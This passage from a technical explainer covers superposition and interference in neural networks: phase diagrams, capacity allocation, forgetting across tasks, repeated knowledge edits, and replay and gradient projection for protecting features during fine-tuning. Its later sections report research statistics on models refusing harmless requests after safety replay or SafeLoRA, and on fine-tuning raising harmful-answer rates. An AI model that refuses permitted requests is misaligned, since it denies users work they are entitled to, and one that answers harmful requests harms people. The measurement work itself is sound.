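At p = 0.3, raising I_2 from 1 to 4 leaves both features in place, with only small adjustments to their arrows. Raising it to 5 makes it better to remove feature 1, whose response falls from about 1 to 0. If I_2 were raised in small steps, the spillover would be mild at every step until the one that removes feature 1. For rare features, the upper limit on I_2 for keeping both is roughly 2/p, so sparsity gives considerable protection against this kind of loss. The range of I_2 that keeps both features shrinks to nothing at p = 4/7, and above that the model should keep only the more important feature.

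The limits depend somewhat on the bias. A model whose biases are fixed at zero cannot output the average of a dropped feature, so the loss from dropping it is p/3 instead. At p = 0.3, this widens the range to 0.18 to 5.7.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes in trained models. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting diagram has three regions, where the model does not represent the second feature, stores it opposite the first, or stores it alone in the dimension. They also calculated a theoretical diagram by comparing the three arrangements above. Both diagrams have sharp boundaries between the regions.

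The formula explains the diagram's shape. The region where the model stores both features should begin at the point where p = 4/7 and the importances are equal, and widen as the features become rarer. Below p = 0.16, it should cover the whole plotted range of importances. Shi and colleagues point out that the diagram from trained models shows the solutions training reached, which may not be the best possible.

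Comparing a few fixed arrangements also leaves out the intermediate ones. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model without biases exactly. The best weights often changed smoothly with sparsity, which explains the blurred area near the point where the three regions meet. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss had two separate minima, so a model can stay in one arrangement even after a different one has a lower loss.

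McGrath also found a regime missing from the diagram. When both features are common and important, their weights can be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each, so each output is roughly the average of the two strengths. The model's lack of a bias seems to explain much of this. With both features always active and equally important, this arrangement has a loss of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one feature and outputting zero for it. If a bias can supply the dropped feature's average instead, the loss from dropping it also falls to 1/12, and sharing the weights no longer has an advantage.

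With three features in two dimensions, a feature can gain a dimension to itself without pushing another one out. Let features 1 and 2 have importance 1 and feature 3 importance I, with p below 4/7. Pairing feature 3 with feature 2 costs p²(1 + I)/6, while pairing features 1 and 2 with each other costs p²/3. The second option is better as soon as I exceeds 1. From then on a step on feature 3 causes no spillover through overlap, and features 1 and 2 interfere with each other instead. (Elhage and colleagues left a triangle of all three out of this comparison. For rare, equally important features it would cost about 0.375p², so it would not win.)

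### Capacity allocation

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of comparison into a general rule. It calls the feature dimensionality D_i the feature's capacity. The capacities can add up to at most the number of dimensions, so training has to divide a limited total among the features. Ivanov and colleagues observed that trained toy models use nearly all of this total, in which case one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some.

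The best division of capacity depends on each feature's marginal benefit, which is how much the loss would fall if the feature received slightly more capacity. Features that share dimensions must all have the same marginal benefit, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that common level even at zero capacity, and it gets a dimension to itself if its marginal benefit is still above that level at full capacity.

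Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a model that computes a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons. A feature's importance is its weight in that sum. Sparsity affects the result through the kurtosis k, which is the average fourth power of a feature's strength divided by the square of its average square. If each feature is active with probability p and its strength when active is spread evenly around zero, then k = 9/(5p), so rarer features have a higher kurtosis. When k is 3 or less (p of at least 0.6), features never share dimensions, and a feature jumps from no dimension to a full one when its importance passes that of the others.

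Their formulas can show how importance changes spillover. The table uses five features in two dimensions, with p = 0.05 (so k = 36) and an importance of 1 for features 2 to 5. Spillover is measured as the total squared shift in the other readouts per unit gained, 1/D_i − 1, from the section on unavoidable shifts.

| Importance of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 1 | Cost of strengthening feature 1 | Capacity of each other feature | Cost of strengthening one of the others |
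|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 3.41 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

A more important feature gets a more exclusive direction, so strengthening it disturbs the other readouts less. The other four features become more crowded, so strengthening any of them causes more interference. If the importance of feature 1 falls below 0.11, the model does not represent it.

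Scherlis and colleagues show that as a feature's vector gets longer, the feature's capacity rises and the vector turns closer to perpendicular to the others in its group. Once it is fully perpendicular, it leaves the group, and its length can then change without affecting the other features' capacity.

The cost column slightly understates the spillover from an important feature. In this model important features also have longer arrows, so a given absolute shift matters more to their neighbours, whose arrows are shorter. If we measure every change as a fraction of the feature's own response, the total spillover from strengthening feature 1 rises from 1.5 at equal importance to 2.0 at double, then falls to 0.9 at triple and 0 once the feature has its own dimension. The toy model of the earlier sections should show less of this effect, because all its readouts have the same target scale.

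How important a feature must be to get a direction to itself also depends on the model. Elhage and colleagues trained their ReLU model on 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. At moderate sparsity, the most important features kept dimensions to themselves while less important ones formed opposite pairs, as the capacity rule predicts. At high sparsity, every feature shared dimensions with others. Scherlis and colleagues compared the two kinds of model and found a large region in the ReLU model where a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2. With six features in three dimensions, some features remained in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions.

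The two-feature thresholds suggest why. Six features in five dimensions need only one opposite pair, which two unimportant features can form. In three dimensions, all six must form opposite pairs, so an important feature can have a dimension to itself only if the model drops another feature or arranges the other five in a pentagon. At p = 0.01, dropping a feature is worthwhile only when the important feature matters about 200 times as much as the rest. Using a pentagon lowers that threshold, but only to a few dozen times. So when features are rare and the layer is crowded, even a strong training signal may leave the important feature overlapping with another.

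### Importance that depends on context

Giving each feature a single fixed importance is a simplification. In a language model, detecting sarcasm may matter a lot in a product review and hardly at all in a contract, while dates may matter mostly in contracts. The model might then let these two features share a direction, since they are rarely important at the same time.

This doesn't work if both features are equally common in both kinds of text. When importance varies independently of the features' strengths, the expected loss depends only on the average importance. For example, suppose each feature has importance 2 in its own half of the texts and 0 in the other half. Storing the pair in opposite directions then gives an expected loss of p²/3, the same as if both importances were always 1. A feature is active just as often where it is unimportant, so it still interferes with the readout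 of the important one.

The result changes if the model can recognise the context, because it could then represent "sarcasm in a review" and "a date in a contract" as separate features. Like other anticorrelated features, these can point in opposite directions without increasing the loss.

The spillover also depends on which inputs the extra importance applies to. In the balanced pentagon, suppose it applies to output 1 only on inputs where feature 1 is active. Feature 1's own response then rises twice as much as before and its neighbours' own responses stay the same, but its cross-responses with them rise by 0.15 per unit gained in its own response, instead of falling by 0.65. If the extra importance applies only where feature 2 is active, the step pushes the two features' arrows apart and both features' own responses fall, even though the extra importance was meant to strengthen feature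 1. A developer who wants to strengthen a feature without creating false responses therefore needs inputs of both kinds.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) repeats the phase-diagram experiment on toy versions of these models, varying the last feature's importance and the features' sparsity. The sharp boundaries largely disappeared as the number of experts grew. In such models, making one feature more important may weaken others gradually, with no threshold at which one suddenly drops out.

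Trained models may also adjust importance from one input to the next. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025), which applied sparse autoencoders to 3D representations, gradually removed features and measured how the error grew. The points at which low-impact features switched on or off were shifted away from the centre. One explanation, which the paper offers as speculation, is that the model moves interference onto features that matter less for the current input. If so, the spillover onto a feature would depend on how much it matters for each input, which a fixed importance cannot capture.

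## What happens over many steps

Most of the results so far describe one gradient step, but fine-tuning usually takes many. We can extend the one-step result to a whole run only if the gradients keep pointing in the same direction. They do, for example, when we train only the readout weights of output i on inputs where feature i alone is active, because every step adds a multiple of the same arrow W_i. If the arrows have length one, the response to feature j then changes by exactly the overlap times the gain, after any number of steps.

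### How long the one-step calculation lasts

With tied weights, growth compounds. If the target keeps rising and each step lengthens feature 1's arrow by 5%, ten steps lengthen it by 63%. In the unit pentagon, its own response rises from 1 to 2.65 and its cross-response with a neighbour from 0.309 to 0.503. As long as the loss depends only on output 1, the arrow keeps its direction, so the earlier ratio cos θ / (2 + δ) still holds with δ as the total growth. The spillover per unit of own response gained falls from 0.15 to 0.12.

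When training builds up a feature that starts out weak, the spillover onto a neighbour can appear before the feature does. Suppose W_1 has a length of only 0.01, its neighbour at 72° has length one, the target is 1 and η is 0.05. At first W_1 grows by about 10% per step. Feature 1's own response is the square of W_1's length, so it only reaches 0.01 after 24 steps, then 0.51 after 48 and 0.93 after 60. The neighbour's false response is proportional to the length itself, so after 24 steps it is 0.03, three times feature 1's own response.

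Directions begin to rotate when the loss also includes the other outputs. The table continues the earlier pentagon example, with the same target of 1.25 for feature 1 and the same learning rate.

| Response | Start | After 1 step | After 10 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own response of feature 1 | 1 | 1.063 | 1.234 | 1.25 |
| Outputs 2 and 5, only feature 1 active | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0.101 | 0 |
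| Own responses of features 2 and 5 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Output 3, only feature 2 active | 0.309 | 0.334 | 0.486 | 0.559 |

The interference between features 2 and 3 rises by 0.4 for each unit that feature 1 gains in the first step, and by 1.0 per unit over the whole run. Feature 1 stops gaining as it nears its target, but its neighbours keep moving until they are perpendicular to it. Extrapolating from the first step therefore underestimates this side effect by a factor of 2.5.

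A bias that hides a small shift, as in an earlier example, can keep hiding it for several steps as it grows. Suppose feature 1 at full strength adds 0.25 to output 2, which has a bias of −0.30. The value before the ReLU is −0.05, so the readout is 0. If W_1 grows by a fraction δ and nothing else moves, the value becomes

0.25 (1 + δ) − 0.30

which reaches zero at δ = 0.2. At 5% growth per step, the value is −0.011 after three steps and 0.004 after four. Tests after each of the first three steps would find no change in output 2, although by the time the arrow has grown by 20%, feature 1's own response before any bias has risen by 44%.

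Even then, the shift is visible only on the strongest inputs. If feature 1's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, output 2 responds falsely on 8% of the inputs that contain feature 1 when the arrow has grown by 30%, and on 20% when it has grown by 50%. Other active features can make the crossing happen earlier. A feature that adds 0.05 to output 2 removes the margin before training begins.

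### Training on one task after another

A model that trains on one task and then on another often gets much worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, trace this loss to changes in individual feature directions. Their "feature-reader" model writes features into a hidden layer as the toy model does, but each task has its own readout vector r and its own target y:

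output = r · Σ_i x_i W_i

Training on a new task moves both r and the feature directions. On one input, the squared-error gradient moves W_i along r, in proportion to the error times x_i. Averaging over the new task's inputs gives their theorem:

average change in W_i = η E_i r

average change in r = η Σ_i E_i W_i

E_i = β_i − Σ_j (r · W_j) C_ij

Here β_i is the average of y x_i, which measures how well feature i predicts the new target. C_ij is the average of x_i x_j, which measures how much features i and j are active together. E_i is the average product of the error (target minus output) and feature i's strength.

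If feature i is never active in the new task, β_i and every C_ij are zero, so the gradient does not move W_i. Weight decay still shrinks it. If decay removes 0.01% of its length per step, W_i has 37% of its original length after 10,000 steps. If both tasks use the same readout r, training also moves r along the directions of the active features, which changes the response to any inactive feature that overlaps with them.

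Features that are active in both tasks are at greater risk, especially if the tasks use them in conflicting ways. Suppose the old readout vector equals W_i, the new one has a dot product of 0.6 with it, both have length one and feature i is the only active feature. If the new target is t times the feature's strength, the first step changes the old task's response to feature i by

0.6 (t − 0.6) η C_ii

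This is 0.24ηC_ii if the new task uses the feature in the same way (t = 1), −0.36ηC_ii if it doesn't use the feature (t = 0), and −0.96ηC_ii if it uses the feature with the opposite sign (t = −1).

Masip and colleagues tested the theory on a sequence of five tasks, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active on 10% of inputs, and five readouts per task. When each task activated only its own features, the model forgot little. When all features were active in every task but each task's targets depended on only some of them, it forgot the most. The old features' vectors became shorter and overlapped more.

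More readouts per task increased the damage. A feature that the new task doesn't need is unaffected by the gradient if its direction is perpendicular to every new readout vector, but p independent readouts leave only m − p dimensions for such directions.

Depth increased forgetting too, even though the added layers were linear. When tasks shared features, deeper models lost almost all the capacity they had allocated to old features. Models trained on disjoint tasks lost little capacity but still forgot, apparently because the feature vectors changed length and the old readouts no longer matched them. The theorem's protection assumes that training can move each feature's vector separately. In a deeper model, all features pass through the same later matrices, so a gradient update on active features also moves the vectors of inactive features that overlap with them.

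### Fading in a vision transformer

Masip and colleagues then looked for the same changes in a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on five pairs of image classes in turn, starting with dogs and trucks, and gave each pair its own output weights. They followed features through training with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several models and a separate direction for each feature in each model.

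Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as training went on. In the layer before the output, the overlap between the most important features stayed fairly stable, but their vectors lengthened while the model trained on their own pair and mostly shrank afterwards. Masip and colleagues call this shrinking "fading". They built new output weights from the features' later directions, which should have restored the accuracy if outdated output weights were the only problem. This worked for the first pair but barely helped the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause. But they tried only one way of rebuilding the weights, and retraining them on the old images might have recovered more.

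Overlap mattered more when all ten classes shared one set of output weights. With shared weights, training on new images also pushes the outputs for old classes towards zero, which suppresses any active feature those outputs use. Masip and colleagues describe the case study as preliminary because the model was small and a crosscoder's features are only approximations.

### Losses that a new readout can repair

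A model can forget even when its hidden layer has lost no information. Suppose training rotates the unit pentagon by 30° but leaves the readout vectors where they were. Feature 1's response drops to 0.87 and one neighbour's false response rises to 0.74. Rotating the readout vectors by the same angle restores every response exactly, because the overlaps between the arrows have not changed.

Refitting the readout cannot help if two arrows have merged, because the hidden layer then holds only a combined strength for both features. Fading is an intermediate case. If a feature's arrow shrinks by half, doubling its readout vector restores the response but also doubles the interference from any features that overlap with it.

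Masip and colleagues measured how much accuracy on earlier tasks their feature-reader model lost, first with the original readouts and then with refitted ones.

| Features shared between tasks | How tasks use shared features | Accuracy lost, original readouts | Accuracy lost, refitted readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | In the same way | 21% | Almost none |
| Half | In unrelated ways | 26% | 12% |
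| All | In opposite ways | 33% | 16% |

The first row shows that strengthening a feature can make existing readouts inaccurate. Later tasks lengthened the shared features' arrows by about 44%, so the old readouts, which had been accurate for shorter arrows, gave responses that were too large. In the last row the arrows also grew, but refitting recovered only half of the loss. Masip and colleagues think the new tasks rearranged the features so that interference which used to cancel in the old outputs no longer did.

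When all features were shared, unrelated uses caused the largest loss with the original readouts, at 36%. This reverses the order in the one-step example, where opposite uses did more damage than no use. Over a long run, training on a task that uses a feature with the opposite sign still keeps the feature's arrow long, while training on a task that doesn't use the feature does nothing to preserve it.

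A feature's strength also affects how well it survives. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a series of tasks with separate features and fitted an equation to the changes in arrow length. Short arrows with high overlap shrank most, while long arrows resisted shrinking even when they overlapped heavily. The one-step formula does not predict this, because it implies that a step that pushes a neighbour away shortens the neighbour's arrow by the same fraction whatever its length. The researchers measured arrow lengths rather than accuracy, and their models kept training on some old examples, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning on new data alone.

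### Repeated knowledge edits

Knowledge editing provides evidence about repeated changes to language models. An earlier section gave the fraction p of an edit that reaches another stored fact. In 2024, Hu and colleagues extended the calculation to a sequence of edits. Each edit adds a correction to the same weight matrix, so after n edits the result for fact j has shifted by

Σ_i p_ij δ_i

where δ_i is the change that edit i had to make and p_ij is the fraction of it that reaches fact j. As with a single edit, the shift is zero if the keys are perpendicular after rescaling. Otherwise the first edits suffer most, since every later edit can disturb them.

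A single large fraction can matter more than many small ones. In the first layer of several models, Hu and colleagues found a fraction above 0.95 between the Russian poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit in that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French.

Hu and colleagues conclude that interference accumulates linearly and eventually ruins the model, but linear growth requires the shifts to point in similar directions. If their directions are unrelated, the shifts partly cancel, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits. For example, suppose each edit makes a change of size 1 and a fraction 0.03 of it carries over to an unrelated fact. A thousand edits would then shift that fact by 30 if the shifts all point the same way, but by only about 0.95 if their directions are random.

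Later work found signs of both patterns. In models that handle images and text, *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that successive edits reused the same part of the weights and mostly pushed it in the same direction, which overwrote earlier edits. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested got worse as edits accumulated, with a sharp drop by 50 edits. With methods that fine-tune the weights, the most recent edits were retained much better than the earliest, as the sum predicts.

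*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this decline can be slow. The paper studies editors that keep a running average of the gradients from past edits, subtract it from each new gradient and rescale the result. Subtracting the average removes the part that edits have in common, which would otherwise add up linearly. Successive updates became almost perpendicular and stayed limited in size. Without this normalisation, performance collapsed.

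Their own editor recalled edited facts with 81% accuracy after 17,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and with 72% accuracy after 500,000. An older method, MEMIT, scored close to zero on the same model after 17,000. So interference from superposition does not set a fixed limit of a few hundred edits. However, their proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes less and less as editing continues, and its result that updates are perpendicular on average applies only to unrelated edits.

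### Sudden reorganisation

The features have moved gradually so far, but Elhage and colleagues also saw abrupt changes when they tracked the feature dimensionality D_i of many features during training. In a model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, these dimensionalities stayed level for long periods and then jumped, with some features swapping places. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments. They suspected that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

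Chen and colleagues explain the plateaus in a model with six features, two dimensions and one active feature at a time. They prove that several regular polygons are critical points, arrangements at which the gradient is zero. Training slows near such a point, and the loss stays almost constant until the weights have drifted far enough in a direction that lowers it. The short arrow in the earlier example behaves similarly. Its response is barely visible for 24 steps and then rises rapidly.

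In some of their runs, the model moved from a square with two features missing to a pentagon with one missing. By their formula, this lowers the loss from 0.111 to 0.069. A hexagon with all six features would lower it to 0.048, but they never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon. A model can therefore remain in an arrangement even when another has a lower loss.

The move from square to pentagon also affects features that the model already represented. Neighbours in the square are perpendicular, so they do not interfere. In the trained pentagon from an earlier section, each feature at full strength produces a false readout of 0.14 for each of its neighbours. A one-step calculation on the square would predict no interference between those neighbours.

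These jumps occurred while small models trained on unchanging data. Fine-tuning could trigger similar jumps by changing which arrangement of features is best, as a large rise in importance did in the last section's two-feature model.

### Learning features in parallel

Spillover can also speed up learning. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reproduce 1,024 features, each multiplied by a fixed positive number. The i-th feature was active with probability proportional to i^(−a), so later features were rarer.

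Without superposition, the model learned each feature independently. After training time t, it had learned a fraction

1 − e^(−ηλ_i t)

of feature i's target, where λ_i is proportional to i^(−a). With a = 1.1, the 100th feature takes about 158 times as long as the first. The model therefore learned the features in order of frequency, and at one point in mid-training it had learned only about 400 of them.

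In the model with superposition, the features were squeezed into fewer dimensions along fixed random directions, and a matrix was trained inside that space. This model learned all the features at similar rates. The two-overlap product from the section on single steps helps explain why. Because the same directions are used for writing and reading, the product for another feature's own response is a squared overlap, which is never negative. In 512 dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/512, so a step that raises one feature's own response by one unit raises those of the other 1,023 features by about two units in total. These increases help because every target is a positive multiple of its feature.

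With superposition, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/t during the middle of training, whatever the features' frequencies. Without superposition and with a = 1.1, it fell in proportion to t^(−0.09) when all features had the same multiplier. At that rate, training ten times as long removes about 19% of the loss, compared with 90% under the 1/t law. Superposition's advantage is temporary, because the narrower model eventually reaches a loss it cannot go below, while the full-width model can learn every feature perfectly.

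The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of superposition. The narrower models had a ReLU and trainable biases, which the full-width model lacked, and the 1/t law appeared only with these additions. Chen, Chen and colleagues do not have a full explanation for it. The narrower models' feature vectors were also fixed, so training could not rotate or lengthen them as it does in the toy model. Interference could change only through the biases and the matrix between those vectors.

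## Ways to strengthen one feature and protect the rest

A developer who wants to change only one feature can take smaller steps, keep old data in the loss, project the gradient, make the feature directions more orthogonal, or confine the update to some of the weights. To compare these methods fairly, we have to hold the feature's gain fixed, because a method that strengthens the feature less will usually cause less spillover too. The next section covers another option, filtering the training data by feature similarity.

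### Taking smaller steps

Halving the learning rate halves the trained response's gain from a small step and the shifts in all other responses, because the same factor ηe multiplies every change. The other responses therefore shift just as much per unit of gain, as they did with the penalty on weight movement in an earlier section.

A ReLU threshold can prevent visible spillover from a small gain. In the pentagon with trained biases, feature 1 at half strength can gain about 0.23 before its neighbours' outputs rise above zero. A gain of 0.2 therefore causes no visible spillover, while a gain of 0.4 raises each neighbour's output by about 0.05. But the smaller gain uses up most of this margin, so two gains of 0.2 have the same result as one gain of 0.4.

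Smaller steps can also help for a different reason. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same Spanish loss. Models fine-tuned with lower learning rates forgot less English, but below a certain rate, further cuts only increased the number of steps. Lower rates likely helped because they avoid the second-order effects that large steps add, though the first-order spillover remains.

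### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old data into the new training, so that the loss keeps terms for the other features. To see what this can achieve, suppose we train only the readout vector of output 1 and ask for a gain of e. We add a penalty of λ times the squared change in the output's response to each of the other features. If c is the least total squared shift per unit gained, as defined earlier, a gain of g costs at least cg². Training then settles at the gain that minimises

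(e − g)² + λcg²

which is

g = e / (1 + λc)

For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), c is zero, so output 1 gains the full amount and its response to feature 2 does not change. Replay finds the required change, along (1, −0.75), without being given the feature directions. Adding a third feature at (0, 1) raises c to 0.22, and with λ = 1 the output gains 82% of the intended amount. In the pentagon, c = 1.5 and the output gains only 40%. The shifts also shrink to 40%, so each neighbour still moves by 0.309 per unit gained, and replay has the same effect as taking a smaller step.

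Marek and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematics while penalising changes in its predictions on general text. The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting, and it worked about as well with text the model had generated itself as with its original training data. But a model with 6 million parameters that had already trained on 100 billion tokens had little spare capacity. It could learn Spanish only by losing English, and a strong penalty stopped small or heavily trained models from reaching the target loss. Capacity in this sense is not the same as a count of hidden dimensions, but in both cases the new training stalls before it reaches its target.

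Replay also fails to protect features that the replayed data leave out. If we replay only feature 2 in the pentagon, feature 1 gains the full amount and feature 2 is protected, but feature 5 moves twice as much as before (the next subsection gives the calculation). Developers can broaden the data by combining sources. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of the base model's original post-training data and examples that the base model generated.

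The training targets used for the old data also matter. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained language models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, adding 500 safety examples to the 5,000 for each task. One version of replay trained the model on supplied answers, which refused harmful requests and complied with harmless ones. Another, called logit matching, only trained the model to keep its raw output scores close to those of the original model. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over three task orders. The harmless requests in the table superficially resemble harmful ones.

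| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| With logit matching | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| With supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% |

Logit matching kept the model close to its original behaviour, which included answering about half of the harmful requests. Replay with supplied answers trained the model to refuse more often than it originally had, and this spilled over to harmless requests. In two of the task orders, raising the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50% lowered refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 15 percentage points and raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise found that too many safety examples made a model reject harmless queries.

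Logit matching also did well in an earlier comparison of methods for preserving safety, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025). It gave the best balance of safety and task performance across three tasks and three model families.

Replay also takes computing time. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety fine-tuning run took 1 hour 49 minutes alone and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in.

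### Projecting the gradient

Projection removes the part of a step that would move a protected response. If W_2 has length one and we want to protect readout 2, the push along W_1 becomes

W_1 − (W_1 · W_2) W_2

which is perpendicular to W_2. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), this gives (0.64, −0.48), a shorter version of (1, −0.75). The push has no spillover, but at the same learning rate feature 1 gains only 64% as much.

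In the pentagon, W_1 · W_2 = 0.309 and the projected push is W_1 − 0.309W_2. It raises readout 1 by 1 − 0.309² = 0.905, so we divide by 0.905 to get a gain of 1. The other neighbour's readout then changes by

(0.309 + 0.309 × 0.809) / 0.905 = 0.618

This is twice its original shift. The table gives all the shifts before the ReLU for a gain of 1, as well as the gain from a step at the original learning rate.

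| Protected feature | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 | Total squared shift | Gain at the original learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.618 | 0.618 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Feature 3 | 1.618 | 0 | −1.618 | −1 | 6.24 | 0.35 |

Protecting feature 2 shifts its spillover onto the other features and increases the total. Protecting feature 3 is much worse. W_3 points largely away from W_1, so removing the step's component along W_3 leaves a step that points mostly along W_2, and readout 2 rises by more than readout 1, the intended target. Protecting any two of the other features leaves no step at all, because their directions span the plane.

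So when no free direction exists, projection shifts the spillover to unprotected features. The cost depends on how much of W_i lies among the protected directions. For n evenly spread unit directions in m dimensions, if a fraction f of W_i's squared length lies in their span, the total squared shift per unit gained is

(n/m) / (1 − f) − 1

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and nothing protected, the total is 9. If we protect 100 features unrelated to feature i, f is about 0.1 and the total rises only to about 10. If we protect 500, it rises to 19. Protecting a few behaviours in a large model may therefore raise the total only slightly, even though protecting all of them would be impossible.

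### Projection in language models

Methods for language models usually project in weight space, with the gradients of whole losses in place of feature directions. One such method, A-GEM, stores some old examples and compares their average gradient s with the new task's gradient g. Alssum and colleagues adapted it to safety. If g · s is negative, the new step would raise the loss on the stored examples, so the method replaces g with

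g − (g · s / |s|²) s

Otherwise it leaves g unchanged. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to fine-tuning data in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful. The paper's method, SafeGrad, kept the rate of harmful answers between 3.3% and 4.4%, with task accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. With only safety examples mixed into the data, the rate rose from 3.1% to 37.5% as the share of harmful examples grew. However, SafeGrad also includes a replay term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of projection.

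The rule acts only when the gradients conflict. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine between the task and safety gradients of −0.16 for entirely harmful data and 0.02 for harmless data, so the harmless data produced no conflict on average. Yet harmless fine-tuning can damage safety too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found comparable damage without conflicting examples and attributed it to changes in how internal safety signals drive the model's output.

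Sun and colleagues tested the reverse, using projection to protect general abilities while strengthening safety. Their method, OGPSA, computes a gradient for each ability it should protect and removes the components along these gradients from every safety update. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on preferences between pairs of answers, with one protected direction for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge, fell from 3.3% to 1.6% without projection and stayed at 3.4% with it. Safety scores also rose more with projection. In their comparison of training times, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, which was between the times for plain fine-tuning and replay.

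Their other results show where the protection ends:

- Protecting only helpfulness left SimpleQA accuracy at 1.9%, while protecting only truthfulness gave 3.2%.
- In a version that trained on example answers, the score on AdvGLUE, a robustness test outside the protected set, fell from 77.6 to 69.7. Without projection it fell to 69.5.
- When they computed the protected directions once and never updated them, SimpleQA accuracy fell to 1.5%, no better than without projection.

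The last result shows that a projection can go out of date, which also happens in the toy model. With fixed readouts, one can repeat a projected push without ever moving the protected readout. With tied weights, suppose we train feature 1's own response in the unit pentagon and protect its cross-response with feature 2. If T is the total distance moved, in multiples of the first projected gradient, the cross-response becomes

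0.309 − 0.589T²

A first step of T = 0.02 changes it by only 0.0002. Ten such steps in the same direction change it by 0.024, a hundred times as much. (In this case the interference happens to fall.)

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. The fine-tuning gradient may start perpendicular to the weight directions that safety depends on, but it turns as the weights move. After training time t, this can move the weights a distance proportional to t² along these directions. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows with t⁴ early in training. The theorem assumes that the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. Experiments on two small language models confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but did not test the t⁴ law. The result is a reason to update the protected directions during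 training, as OGPSA does.

Researchers still dispute how well projection isolates safety in practice. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that removing the projection from its method raised harmful answers from 3.6% to 52.0% but barely changed task accuracy (28.0% with projection, 28.6% without). We would expect this if there is plenty of room outside the protected directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), however, found that helpful and harmful fine-tuning move the weights in strongly overlapping directions, so no linear projection could cleanly separate safety from other learning. The two results are compatible if a projection can protect behaviour on particular prompts without capturing everything that safety depends on.

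SafeLoRA, another projection method, uses the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment as its safety directions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that the method projects an update onto these directions only if the update differs enough from its projection. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their fine-tuned models. For Llama-3-8B, harmful answers fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The original model had refused 72.4% of those requests, so the projection partly restored the original model's behaviour, including its excessive caution. At the same setting, Mistral's harmful answers did not fall.

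### Making directions more orthogonal

A developer could also reduce the overlaps before strengthening the feature, instead of correcting each step. In the pentagon, we could give feature 1 a dimension to itself, so that a later step on it causes no spillover through overlap. But the other four features then have to share the one remaining dimension. The model can represent two of them in opposite directions and has to drop the other two. This raises the total squared error on the five single-feature inputs from 0.955 to 2 before the strengthening begins.

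In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried a milder version in a language model. They started with a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 feature directions and trained it with a penalty on the squared overlaps between those directions. They then inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, froze its feature directions, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematics problems with everything passing through the autoencoder. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between the models with and without the penalty.

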